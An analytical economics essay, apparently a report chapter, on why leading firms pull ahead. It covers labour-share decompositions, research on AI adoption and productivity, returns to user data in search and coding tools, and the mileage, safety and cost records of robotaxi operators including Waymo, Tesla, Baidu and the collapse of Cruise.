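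The labour share is the part of a firm's or an economy's income that goes to workers. Large firms tend to have low labour shares because they charge higher mark-ups. Suppose one firm pays 40 percent of its value added to workers, another pays 70 percent, and each produces half of their industry's value added. The industry's labour share is 55 percent. If the first firm grows to produce 80 percent of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share falls to 46 percent, even though each firm's own labour share is unchanged.

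Payroll fell by 16.1 percentage points as a share of value added in American manufacturing. The change in the average surviving firm accounted for 2.9 points, and reallocation between surviving firms for 13.2, while the effects of firms entering and leaving cancelled out. Figures for value added don't exist for the other sectors, so Autor and colleagues compared all six by the ratio of payroll to sales:

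| Sector (change in percentage points) | Average surviving firm | Reallocation between survivors | Entry and exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1982–2012 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail, 1982–2012 | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale, 1982–2012 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services, 1982–2012 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transport, 1992–2012 | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
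| Finance, 1992–2012 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

Reallocation lowered the ratio everywhere, but only in manufacturing did the total fall by much, and in finance it rose.

The method may also overstate the importance of reallocation. The first column counts every surviving firm equally, so if a giant firm's labour share falls, the average barely moves and most of the change appears under reallocation. When Autor and colleagues used methods that weight firms by size, change within firms mattered more, and it came mainly from the largest ones. The leaders therefore took a larger part of their markets while paying a smaller part of their income to workers.

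### Slower diffusion or larger fixed costs

Economists disagree about why followers fell behind, and the cause affects how long the gap should last. In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), Akcigit and Ates built a model in which leaders and followers compete by investing in innovation. They used it to compare possible causes of rising concentration and falling entry of new firms, and found that a decline in the spread of knowledge from leaders to followers explained these trends best. They had suggested this decline as a possible cause in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (2021).

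The model gives only indirect evidence of this slowdown, inferred from its consequences, so direct evidence matters. Akcigit and Ates found that the firms with the most patents were receiving a growing share of new ones, which suggests that leaders use patents to keep followers from copying them. A large firm can also buy a promising patent and leave the technology unused, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of their work. Autor and colleagues measured how quickly new patents cite older ones and found that concentration rose more in industries where citation had slowed. However, patent citations provide little information about knowledge that firms never patent, including most knowledge of how to organise work.

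In *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024), Maarten De Ridder offers an explanation that doesn't depend on leading firms keeping secrets. Software costs a lot to develop but very little for each additional use. Suppose a system costs $1 million a year and cuts the cost of each unit from $10 to $9. A firm that sells 5 million units gains $4 million a year after paying for the system. A firm that sells 500,000 units would lose $500,000 a year, so it would be right not to buy the system even if it knew exactly how it worked.

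In De Ridder's model, some firms are better than others at using software to cut their costs. They can undercut rivals that have a better product, which discourages those rivals from innovating. Productivity therefore rises at first but later grows more slowly than before. This fits the OECD data, where leading firms are strong but overall growth is weak. In the model, a lead can also reinforce itself, because a larger firm spreads the same software cost over more sales.

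### Proprietary systems, skills and competition policy

James Bessen, in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020), puts more weight on systems that firms build for themselves. Walmart's systems for tracking its supply chain and stock, for example, were arguably out of reach for smaller competitors. Bessen found that industries that invested more in such systems became more concentrated. Growing firms can also afford more software, so he tried to isolate the investment that did not result from firms' success, and still found the link. Rivals can't buy such systems from a supplier, as they could the trading firms' chips.

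Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that the technology is only part of the investment. A firm must also retrain staff, redesign its processes and often change its products, and this work costs money long before it raises output. Leading firms may have pulled ahead only because they started this work earlier. If so, the gap should shrink as laggards finish the same work, whereas the fixed costs De Ridder describes would keep small firms behind permanently. Data that end in 2013 can't distinguish a long delay from a permanent disadvantage.

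The remaining explanation is weak competition policy, and the evidence for it conflicts. Autor and colleagues doubt that lax American antitrust enforcement was the main cause, because they found similar trends in Europe, where authorities had been tougher on large firms. They also found that productivity and patenting grew faster in industries with rising concentration. But these relationships are weak. In manufacturing, the correlation between changes in the four largest firms' market share and changes in multi-factor productivity was only 0.055, so each accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variation in the other.

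*How EU Markets Became More Competitive Than US Markets* (2018), by Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, reached a different conclusion about Europe. It found less concentration and lower excess profits there than in the United States, and credited stronger antitrust enforcement. The labour share also differs by country. *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020), by Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton, found that, excluding housing, it had been roughly stable in most large European economies. Superstar firms could exist in all these countries, but their effect on workers' income evidently depends on something else as well.

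Andrews and colleagues tested a different kind of policy, the rules that restrict entry and competition in ten service industries across 14 countries. The productivity gap widened more where governments had done less to loosen these rules. In legal and accounting services, the gap grew by 3.8 percent a year. The estimates imply that it would have grown 1.7 percentage points more slowly if governments had reformed those services as fast as telecommunications. Across the industries they examined, slow reform accounted for about 40 percent of the widening. Because governments may have reformed in response to the gap, they also used reforms in other countries to predict each country's own. The effect remained, but the estimate was less precise.

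Explanations based on competition policy and on diffusion overlap. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) attributes the slowdown mainly to distortions in competition that keep knowledge from spreading. When firms are protected from competition, those behind have little reason to copy the leader, and the leader has more ways to stop them. The evidence that followers caught up more slowly is much stronger than the evidence on how much of the slowdown came from patents, fixed costs, missing skills or regulation. The mix of causes probably varied by industry.

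### Firms that adopted AI before agents

In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues used CVs and job advertisements to measure AI investment by the share of a firm's employees with AI skills. They followed listed American firms from 2010 to 2018, when business AI mostly meant software that made predictions from data. Firms whose share of AI-skilled employees grew by one standard deviation more than average had sales growth about 20 percentage points higher over the eight years. The gains went mainly to firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

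Firms might have hired more AI specialists because they were already successful. To test this, Babina and colleagues used firms' existing recruitment links with universities strong in AI research. Firms with such links could hire AI graduates more easily when demand rose, whatever their prospects, and they grew faster. The test is persuasive only if the links did not help firms in other ways, such as by bringing in better engineers of every kind.

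The firms that invested in AI grew larger but did not clearly become more productive. Their employment grew nearly as much as their sales, and Babina and colleagues attribute the growth to new products instead of lower costs. This is closer to the shift of sales towards large firms that Autor and colleagues found than to the OECD's productivity gap.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and colleagues, 2025), based on census surveys of American manufacturers, found that AI lowered productivity and profits in the short run, especially at older firms. Firms that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster. An early adopter could therefore trail its rivals for several years before gaining any lead. The growth comparison covers only firms that survived, so it may leave out some of the adopters that did worst.

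Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that AI raised labour productivity by a small amount, 4 percent on average. Medium-sized and large firms received most of the gain, and firms that also invested in training, software and data gained more. To reduce selection bias, they predicted each firm's AI adoption from that of similar American firms. This removes the effect of a firm's own good management, but not the effect of trends that raise both AI use and productivity among similar firms on both continents.

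The study does not show that the 4 percent is more than a one-time gain. If frontier manufacturers got the whole gain and laggards got none, the gap between them would widen by an amount that took less than two years at the average pace of 2001 to 2013.

Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. Many firms may not yet have turned AI's output into results. The firms using AI were also younger and more productive than the others, so simply comparing the two groups would attribute to AI advantages that its users probably already had.

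These studies record whether a firm uses AI, not how much it lets AI do without human approval. Two firms that differ only in autonomy, like the permissive and cautious software companies, would both count as adopters. The estimates therefore compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, and the autonomy premium between two adopters could be larger or smaller than any of these estimates.

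## Measured returns to user data and network effects

A data flywheel relies on a firm's records of how customers use its product, and rivals usually can't buy those records. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) describes this flywheel as a loop in which more usage provides more data, more data lead to a better product, and a better product attracts more usage.

Suppose that 10 percent more usage provides 10 percent more data, which improves the product by 5 percent, which attracts 2 percent more usage. A firm with a 10 percent lead in usage gains another 2 percent from the first pass through this loop, 0.4 percent from the second and less each time after that, so its lead levels off at 12.5 percent. The loop's strength is the three elasticities multiplied together (1 × 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.2. As in the models of automated research, the strength must reach 1 for a lead to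 keep growing by itself, so one low elasticity can be enough to prevent that growth. If customers ignored small differences in quality, for example, the loop's strength would be close to zero, however much the data improved the product.

### Why the firm with more data can lose

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models an established firm and an entrant that compete on price and learn from their customers. All customers have the same preferences, so one firm makes every sale in a given period. Only that firm learns, so it also makes every later sale.

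A firm that starts with less data can still win the market. Suppose two firms' products are equally good apart from what the firms have learned. The established firm has nothing left to learn, and its data make its product worth $10 more to each customer. The entrant's data add nothing at first, but they add $3 more after each period of sales, up to $15. If both firms value a dollar next period at 90 cents today, the entrant's data are worth an average of $11.06 over time, with later periods counting for less. This is more than $10, so the entrant wins by selling cheaply until its product catches up. If both firms value a dollar next period at only 80 cents, the average is $8.07 and the established firm keeps the market.

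Real customers have different preferences, so a firm in second place usually keeps some of them and continues learning. A lead would therefore probably be less permanent than it is in the model. Hagiu and Wright also show that forcing a leader to share its data can hurt customers, because an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to offer low prices to collect its own.

In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model when a data flywheel would let one developer take over the AI industry. They divide the rate at which a developer turns usage into training data by the rate at which those data go out of date. In their simulation, one of four developers starts with 10 percent more data than the others. When the ratio is below about 1.5, which includes their baseline of 1.2, this advantage fades and the four end up with equal market shares. Above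 1.5, the leader eventually takes the whole market.

The ratio is assumed rather than measured, and the paper's formula does not reproduce the threshold. With the stated values, a developer with 1 percent more capability gains about 1.9 percent more usage, and 1 percent more data adds 0.85 percent to capability growth. The product of these effects is 1.6, which exceeds the restoring force of 0.6. The formula also includes the inflow of new data divided by the amount going out of date, but this equals 1 when the stock of data is steady. Under the formula, every lead should therefore grow, even at the baseline ratio, yet the simulated lead fades at that ratio. The restoring force is also doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper the same parameter makes a lagging developer's model lose value faster, which would widen a lead. The simulation illustrates how a threshold might work, but 1.5 is not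 an estimate for real developers.

### What search engines learn from clicks

Search engines use records of past clicks to decide which results to show, so researchers can measure how much those records improve the results. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and ran the same searches with different amounts of its click data, from 0.1 to 100 percent. Human assessors rated a sample of the results, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing which search engine they came from.

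For the most popular 5 percent of search terms, the quality of Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For the other 95 percent, which made up 74 percent of searches, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all its data, and the results were clearly worse than Google's. A term that Cliqz's users searched for once a week could have been common on Google, which had far more clicks to learn from. But data may not explain the whole gap, because Google may also have a better algorithm for unusual searches.

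*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines how click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result, changed for almost 44,000 search terms that were new to Bing. It estimates that each doubling of the number of searches for a term raised this rate by about half a percentage point. Returns diminish because each doubling takes twice as many searches as the one before.

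Earlier studies found gains of roughly the same size. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), by Di He and colleagues, found that the click-through rate on two large search engines rose by about 2 percentage points between a term's 300th search and its 1,900th, compared with 1.5 points in the Bing estimates. *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023), by Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi, found a rise of 3 to 5 points on Yahoo between the first search and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 points on Bing. Yahoo's results also improved faster when it had personal information about its users.

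Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if it had Google's data. Klein and colleagues describe a similar result from a randomised experiment in China. When a smaller search engine stopped using data from the market leader, the click-through rate on its search suggestions fell by 4.6 percent.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that longer sales histories made Amazon's sales forecasts more accurate, with diminishing returns, but that data on more products did not improve them. A retailer that doubled its range would therefore gain little forecasting accuracy from the extra data, while a new rival would need time to build a sales history.

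### Whether better results attract users

Better results add to a lead only if people notice them and switch. Allcott and colleagues tested whether they do in an experiment with 2,354 desktop users, 96 percent of whom mainly used Google. The researchers offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For some of them, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share in the group fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points.

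Allcott and colleagues then combined both links in a simulation of the American desktop market. Feedback from data added only about 1 percent to the effect of a change in market share, so a 10-point shift would become about 10.1 points. Giving Google's data to Bing left Google's share at 88.9 percent. The researchers call the simulation speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and on data from new search terms only. But the effect of data remained small even when they assumed the strongest response to quality consistent with the experiment.

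This result is compatible with the one from Cliqz, because Bing already had a lot of data while Cliqz was many doublings behind. A data flywheel may help keep newcomers out of a market but do little to widen the gap between two large firms.

Google's lead depends more on habit and on how few of its users have tried Bing. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent chose Bing. Of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33 percent then chose to keep it. Another group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to switch back. Among those who accepted, 46 percent were still using Bing two months later. Some had come to prefer it, while others had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

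In the simulation, removing users' inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's market share from 11 to 24 percent. These obstacles slow the erosion of a lead, which lowers d in the gap equation, but they don't by themselves make a lead grow.

### Coding agents

Coding tools can learn from whether developers accept or reject their suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, an AI code editor, does this. In the article's example, the autocomplete model receives a reward of 0.75 for each accepted suggestion, −0.25 for each rejected one and zero when it makes none. The training therefore favours making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

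The updated model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. These figures measure an improvement in quality but not how many new customers it attracted.

Developers can also create training tasks without customers. In *SWE-smith* (2025), John Yang and colleagues generated 50,000 tasks from 128 public software projects, largely by introducing bugs that the projects' own tests could detect. A rival with few users can do the same, which makes a lead in user data less valuable. Synthetic tasks work best where a program can check the answer. Tests can show that an agent has fixed a bug, but not that a customer wanted the feature or liked the design. User data are harder to replace for those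 judgements.

More autonomy can reduce human feedback. Suppose the cautious software firm's engineers review all 1,000 changes its agents propose. The permissive firm's agents make 1,500 changes, and its engineers inspect 150 of them. The permissive firm has more records of completed work but far fewer human judgements about it. Whether it learns faster depends on how well test results and later faults can replace those judgements.

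### Network effects and shared protocols

A product can learn from its users without having a network effect. In the basic model in Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning*, customers can pick the best offer today without considering what other customers will do. But if the product improves while people are using it, the choice depends on how many others are likely to join. Other customers' choices also matter if the product learns both from all its users and about each individual. Customers then lose value by leaving, so they want to join the firm that will have the most users to learn from later. Hagiu and Wright argue that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

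AI agents could also have ordinary network effects. People who make tools for agents want to reach many users, and users want agents that work with many tools. If one company controlled the connections between agents and tools, its lead in users would attract more tools, which would attract more users.

An open protocol spreads the benefit of a growing network across companies. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A tool maker can build one connector that works with competing agents. The network still gains value as it grows, but much of that gain goes to every company that uses the protocol. In the gap equation, that gain adds to the growth that rivals share. A marketplace that accepted only one company's agents would keep more of the gain for its owner.

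Companies that could switch model suppliers do not always do so. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed AI buyers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and found that only 11 percent had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. The survey does not show whether customers stayed because they were satisfied or because leaving was difficult. A count of complete switches would also miss some of the competition, because a company that uses several suppliers can shift work between them without dropping any.

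### Memory as a reason to stay

Some AI assistants remember a user's projects and preferences from earlier conversations. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) argues that this memory is the strongest form of lock-in so far, because a user who leaves loses an assistant that understands their goals and habits. The paper calls this "Network Effect 2.0" and suggests that an assistant's value grows faster than the amount it remembers.

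Brcic presents no measurements of switching and leaves them to future research. The paper supports its claim about value with Metcalfe's law and Reed's law, which concern connections and groups among the members of a network. It is not obvious why these laws would apply to one person's stored memories. Such memory is also not a network effect in the usual sense, because what an assistant knows about one user does not make it more useful to another.

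Hagiu and Wright's model supports part of the argument, because when a product learns about each customer individually, customers lose more by switching the longer they use it. But such learning earns the leading firm less than learning that improves the product for everyone. Customers know they would benefit from a stronger rival in future, so the leader has to offer better prices to keep them. Memory may therefore help a company keep its existing users but do little to win new ones.

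The search experiment is weak evidence about how strong this effect is. Allcott and colleagues estimated a switching cost of less than a cent for two weeks of search, but Google's results are rarely personal, so its users have little to lose by leaving. A direct test would randomly assign people to use an assistant with or without memory for several months, then offer to pay them to move to a rival. The difference between the payments the two groups required would measure the value of the memory, and letting some people take their records with them would show how much of that value was lock-in.

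## Driverless fleets: what accumulated mileage has bought

Companies that run robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have to learn on public roads, where an error can kill someone, while a search engine that learns by trial and error risks only a bad page of results. Driving experience is slow and expensive to collect, so if any kind of experience gives a leader a lasting advantage, this kind should.

### The experience curve

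In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. The American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern, now known as the experience curve, in 1936. If X is cumulative output and C₁ is the cost of the first unit, then

C(X) = C₁ X^(−n)

where 2^(−n) is the fraction of the cost that remains after a doubling. At a learning rate of 20 percent, that fraction is 0.8 and n is 0.32. A company with ten times the experience then has 10^(−0.32), or about 48 percent, of the cost.

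Suppose a robotaxi company's cost per mile falls by 20 percent each time its total mileage doubles. If the leader has driven 100 million miles and its rival 10 million, the leader's cost per mile is 48 percent of the rival's. If both double their total mileage every year, that percentage stays the same. If each drives 50 million miles a year instead, the totals after two years are 200 million and 110 million, and the leader's cost is 82 percent of the rival's.

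The cost gap G equals n × ln(X_L/X_F), where X_L and X_F are the leader's and the follower's mileage. It widens only while the leader's mileage grows by a larger percentage than the follower's, so the experience curve alone doesn't make k positive. A lead would compound only if lower costs let the leader win a growing share of all driving, for example through cheaper fares.

### Miles, rides and cars in late 2026

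Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo says little about its fleet size, but Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, add up to at least 3,600 cars.

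Tesla started much later. It had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026), and 3.1 million by 18 October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. These figures exclude the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's robotaxis still carry safety drivers. Texas had authorised 811 driverless Teslas by October, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026).

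In December, Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving. To get from 3.1 million to 10 million in 45 days without supervision, the fleet would have needed to average about 150,000 miles a day, compared with about 60,000 in early October.

Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest robotaxi service in China, had driven more than 390 million kilometres (242 million miles) by the end of October, according to *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026), a report on Baidu's quarterly results. That total does not separate driverless from supervised driving.

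| | Waymo | Tesla | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 271 million by June | 3.1 million by mid-October | 242 million by October |
| Supervised miles | Left out | Left out | Not separated |
| Recent pace | About 50 million a quarter | About 1 million in September | About 21 million a quarter |
| Places | 15 metropolitan areas | Parts of 6 metropolitan areas | 30 cities, some only for testing |

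Public figures for other operators are harder to compare. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so nobody could calculate crash rates for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In China, Baidu competes with WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta, and the carmaker XPeng plans to join them in 2027.

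By July, Waymo had driven about 700 times as many driverless miles as Tesla, and by mid-October, if it kept up its pace, a little over 100 times as many. Its lead grew by more than 50 million miles over that period, but the ratio, which determines relative costs on an experience curve, fell almost sevenfold. If each doubling of cumulative mileage cuts cost per mile by 20 percent, Tesla's cost per mile would have been about eight times Waymo's in July and four and a half times in October. A change that large in three months is implausible, so driverless mileage is probably a poor measure of everything a company has learned.

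### What the miles did for safety

Waymo's researchers compare its crashes, which it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with police records for human drivers in the same areas. They adjust the human figures to reflect where in each city Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they also allow for the estimated 32 percent that drivers never report to the police. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

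*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent), and 91 percent fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76 to 98 percent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

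IIHS independently reached a similar result. It reviewed all operators' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than the human rate, though the Austin sample was small.

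These studies measure Waymo's lead over human drivers, not over its competitors. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026) reports a claim by Baidu's founder, Robin Li, that Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times that of human drivers. Without comparable crash and mileage figures, the claim does not show whether Baidu or Waymo is safer.

Waymo's record also shows how much its cars improved as the miles accumulated. The first row below comes from an early study that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, and the other rows come from Waymo's updates, including *From the road* (2026).

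| Total driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes than humans | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% | Not given |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | 82% | 95% |

If the injury rate had followed a 20 percent experience curve from the first row, it would have fallen from 20 percent of the human rate to about 6 percent, but it only fell to 18 percent. Each figure averages old miles with new ones, which hides some improvement, and the early study used different human benchmarks. But the reduction relative to human drivers was the same at 170 million miles as at 271 million, so the 100 million miles in between were about as safe as the earlier ones.

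One reason may be that Waymo has already eliminated most of the crashes its cars can prevent. Of about 182 injury crashes in its record, 88 were rear-end collisions, and a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. Waymo was also expanding into unfamiliar streets, so it may have needed to learn just to keep the rate steady.

The reduction in serious crashes relative to human drivers appears to have grown from 92 to 95 percent, but the change could easily be chance. The latest figure is based on only three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

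### New cities and the cost of a ride

Waymo has become faster at entering new cities. It opened in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS. In September 2026 it started service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa together, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The San Diego service began with about 50 square miles. Less than two months later, Waymo enlarged it as part of an expansion that added nearly 250 square miles across five areas in a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*.

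Experience could explain this acceleration, but so could money and partners, which rivals can also find. In Nashville, the ride-hailing company Lyft maintains, charges and cleans Waymo's cars for a fee, as Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*. Lyft's finance chief expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to scale because of hardware, regulation, operations and public hostility to AI. More driving data would solve few of these problems. Tesla reached six metropolitan areas within nine months of the start of its driverless count. Its zones are smaller and mostly avoid highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

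There is much less evidence on costs, because operators don't publish cost per mile over a long enough period to fit an experience curve. Pony.ai announced in 2025 that the self-driving equipment in its seventh-generation cars cost 70 percent less than in the previous generation. At a learning rate of 20 percent per doubling of experience, a reduction that large would require about 42 times the experience. Some of the reduction probably came from cheaper sensors and computers, which suppliers can sell to every operator.

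Waymo still drives many miles without passengers, despite its size. In September 2026, its busiest month in California, it completed 1.53 million rides there but drove nearly half its miles empty, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Fares from each mile with a passenger therefore have to cover the cost of almost two miles of driving.

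### Why ordinary miles lose value

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers measured how driving models improve with data and computing power. They trained 84 models to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. The data covered 5.6 million miles and 447,000 hours, all with a human safety driver at the wheel.

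Prediction error fell as a power law in training compute, but it approached a floor. The researchers suspect that the floor came partly from limited data and partly from the simple scene descriptions given to the models. Larger models also had fewer collisions in simulation, and their progress along the route was closer to that of human drivers.

Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best use of ten times the computing power was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as much data. A company whose mileage grows faster than its computing capacity will therefore have trouble using all the extra miles. Much of the data it collects is also repetitive, because most driving is uneventful, such as going straight.

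The amount of data in the study is not hard to match. Waymo's driverless fleet now covers 5.6 million miles in about ten days, and a newcomer running 200 cars for eight hours a day could collect 447,000 hours in about nine months. But driving models need far more data for their size than language models do. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more computing for training on data.

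### Why rare failures need so many

A company needs many more miles to measure rare events than common ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concluded that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Serious collisions happen too rarely to detect such differences over that distance.

If a fleet drives N miles without a certain kind of crash, the true rate is probably below 3/N, because a higher rate would produce at least one crash 95 percent of the time. Human drivers on Waymo's routes have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet with none could show that it was better after 0.8 million miles. They have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet with none of those would need about 14 million miles. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, it would need 300 million,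 more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.

Tesla reported no injuries in its 3.1 million driverless miles, where it estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes. If the records are complete, this is good evidence that its cars have injury crashes less often than the estimated human rate on the roads they use. But a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 12 percent chance of no injury crashes over that distance, so Tesla's record can't show which company is safer. It provides almost no evidence about serious crashes, because human drivers would probably have had none over the same distance.

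Large fleets also find more problems to fix. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles, Waymo encounters it about five times a quarter, while a company that has driven 3.1 million miles in total has had only a 27 percent chance of encountering it. Baniodeh and colleagues cite research in which adding examples of unusual situations substantially improved driving models. This is the best argument that a mileage lead is valuable, but it holds only if rivals have no easier way to find or create the same situations.

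### Supervised miles, simulation and hired engineers

Tesla has far more supervised driving to learn from than Waymo has driverless driving. In autumn 2026, Tesla's customers held 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised system, called Full Self-Driving. If each subscriber used it for only 500 miles a month, together they would drive three times Waymo's total driverless mileage every month. Tesla's driverless service was still much smaller than Waymo's, so total mileage alone does not explain which company was ahead.

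Supervised miles are less useful than driverless miles for proving that a car can drive alone, because a human prevents some of the crashes that would reveal the car's faults. When the human takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done next. Supervised miles are probably still worth something, since they may have helped Tesla expand quickly once it began driverless service.

A follower can also learn from other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of surrounding road users and found that ten observed miles were worth two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. Waymo's cars recorded all the observations, so footage from other cameras might be worth less. Still, a rival could learn something from the Waymo cars that its own cars encounter on the road.

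Simulation reduces the leader's advantage in rare events by letting rivals generate their own. Baidu's Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. That is about a quarter of what Apollo Go's cars drive on real roads each day, but engineers can fill a simulation with near-collisions and skip the uneventful hours. But they can only include dangers they know about, and simulated people may not behave like real ones.

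A company can enter late without Waymo's mileage, but it needs more than public code. Engineers who change employers take knowledge with them. Former Baidu engineers founded Pony.ai and WeRide, for example, and both became competitors of Baidu. Free software has helped followers less so far. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of driving competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

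### How Cruise lost its place

In 2023, Waymo's closest American rival was Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors. Cruise had reported about 750,000 driverless miles in San Francisco to the state regulator, and Waymo about one million, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Cruise's crash rate was higher, though both samples were small.

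On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the software had not recognised that a person was under the car.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed this account. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Its cars returned to the roads in 2024, but only with human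 drivers on board. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and moved the technology into driver assistance.

The crash was only one reason Cruise closed. General Motors also blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition. But without permits, Cruise could neither earn money from its earlier miles nor add driverless ones, while Waymo kept expanding. The gap equation has no term for a sudden loss like this. A company that removes its safety drivers sooner collects driverless miles sooner, but it may lose the right to collect more, which makes early autonomy riskier than it looks.

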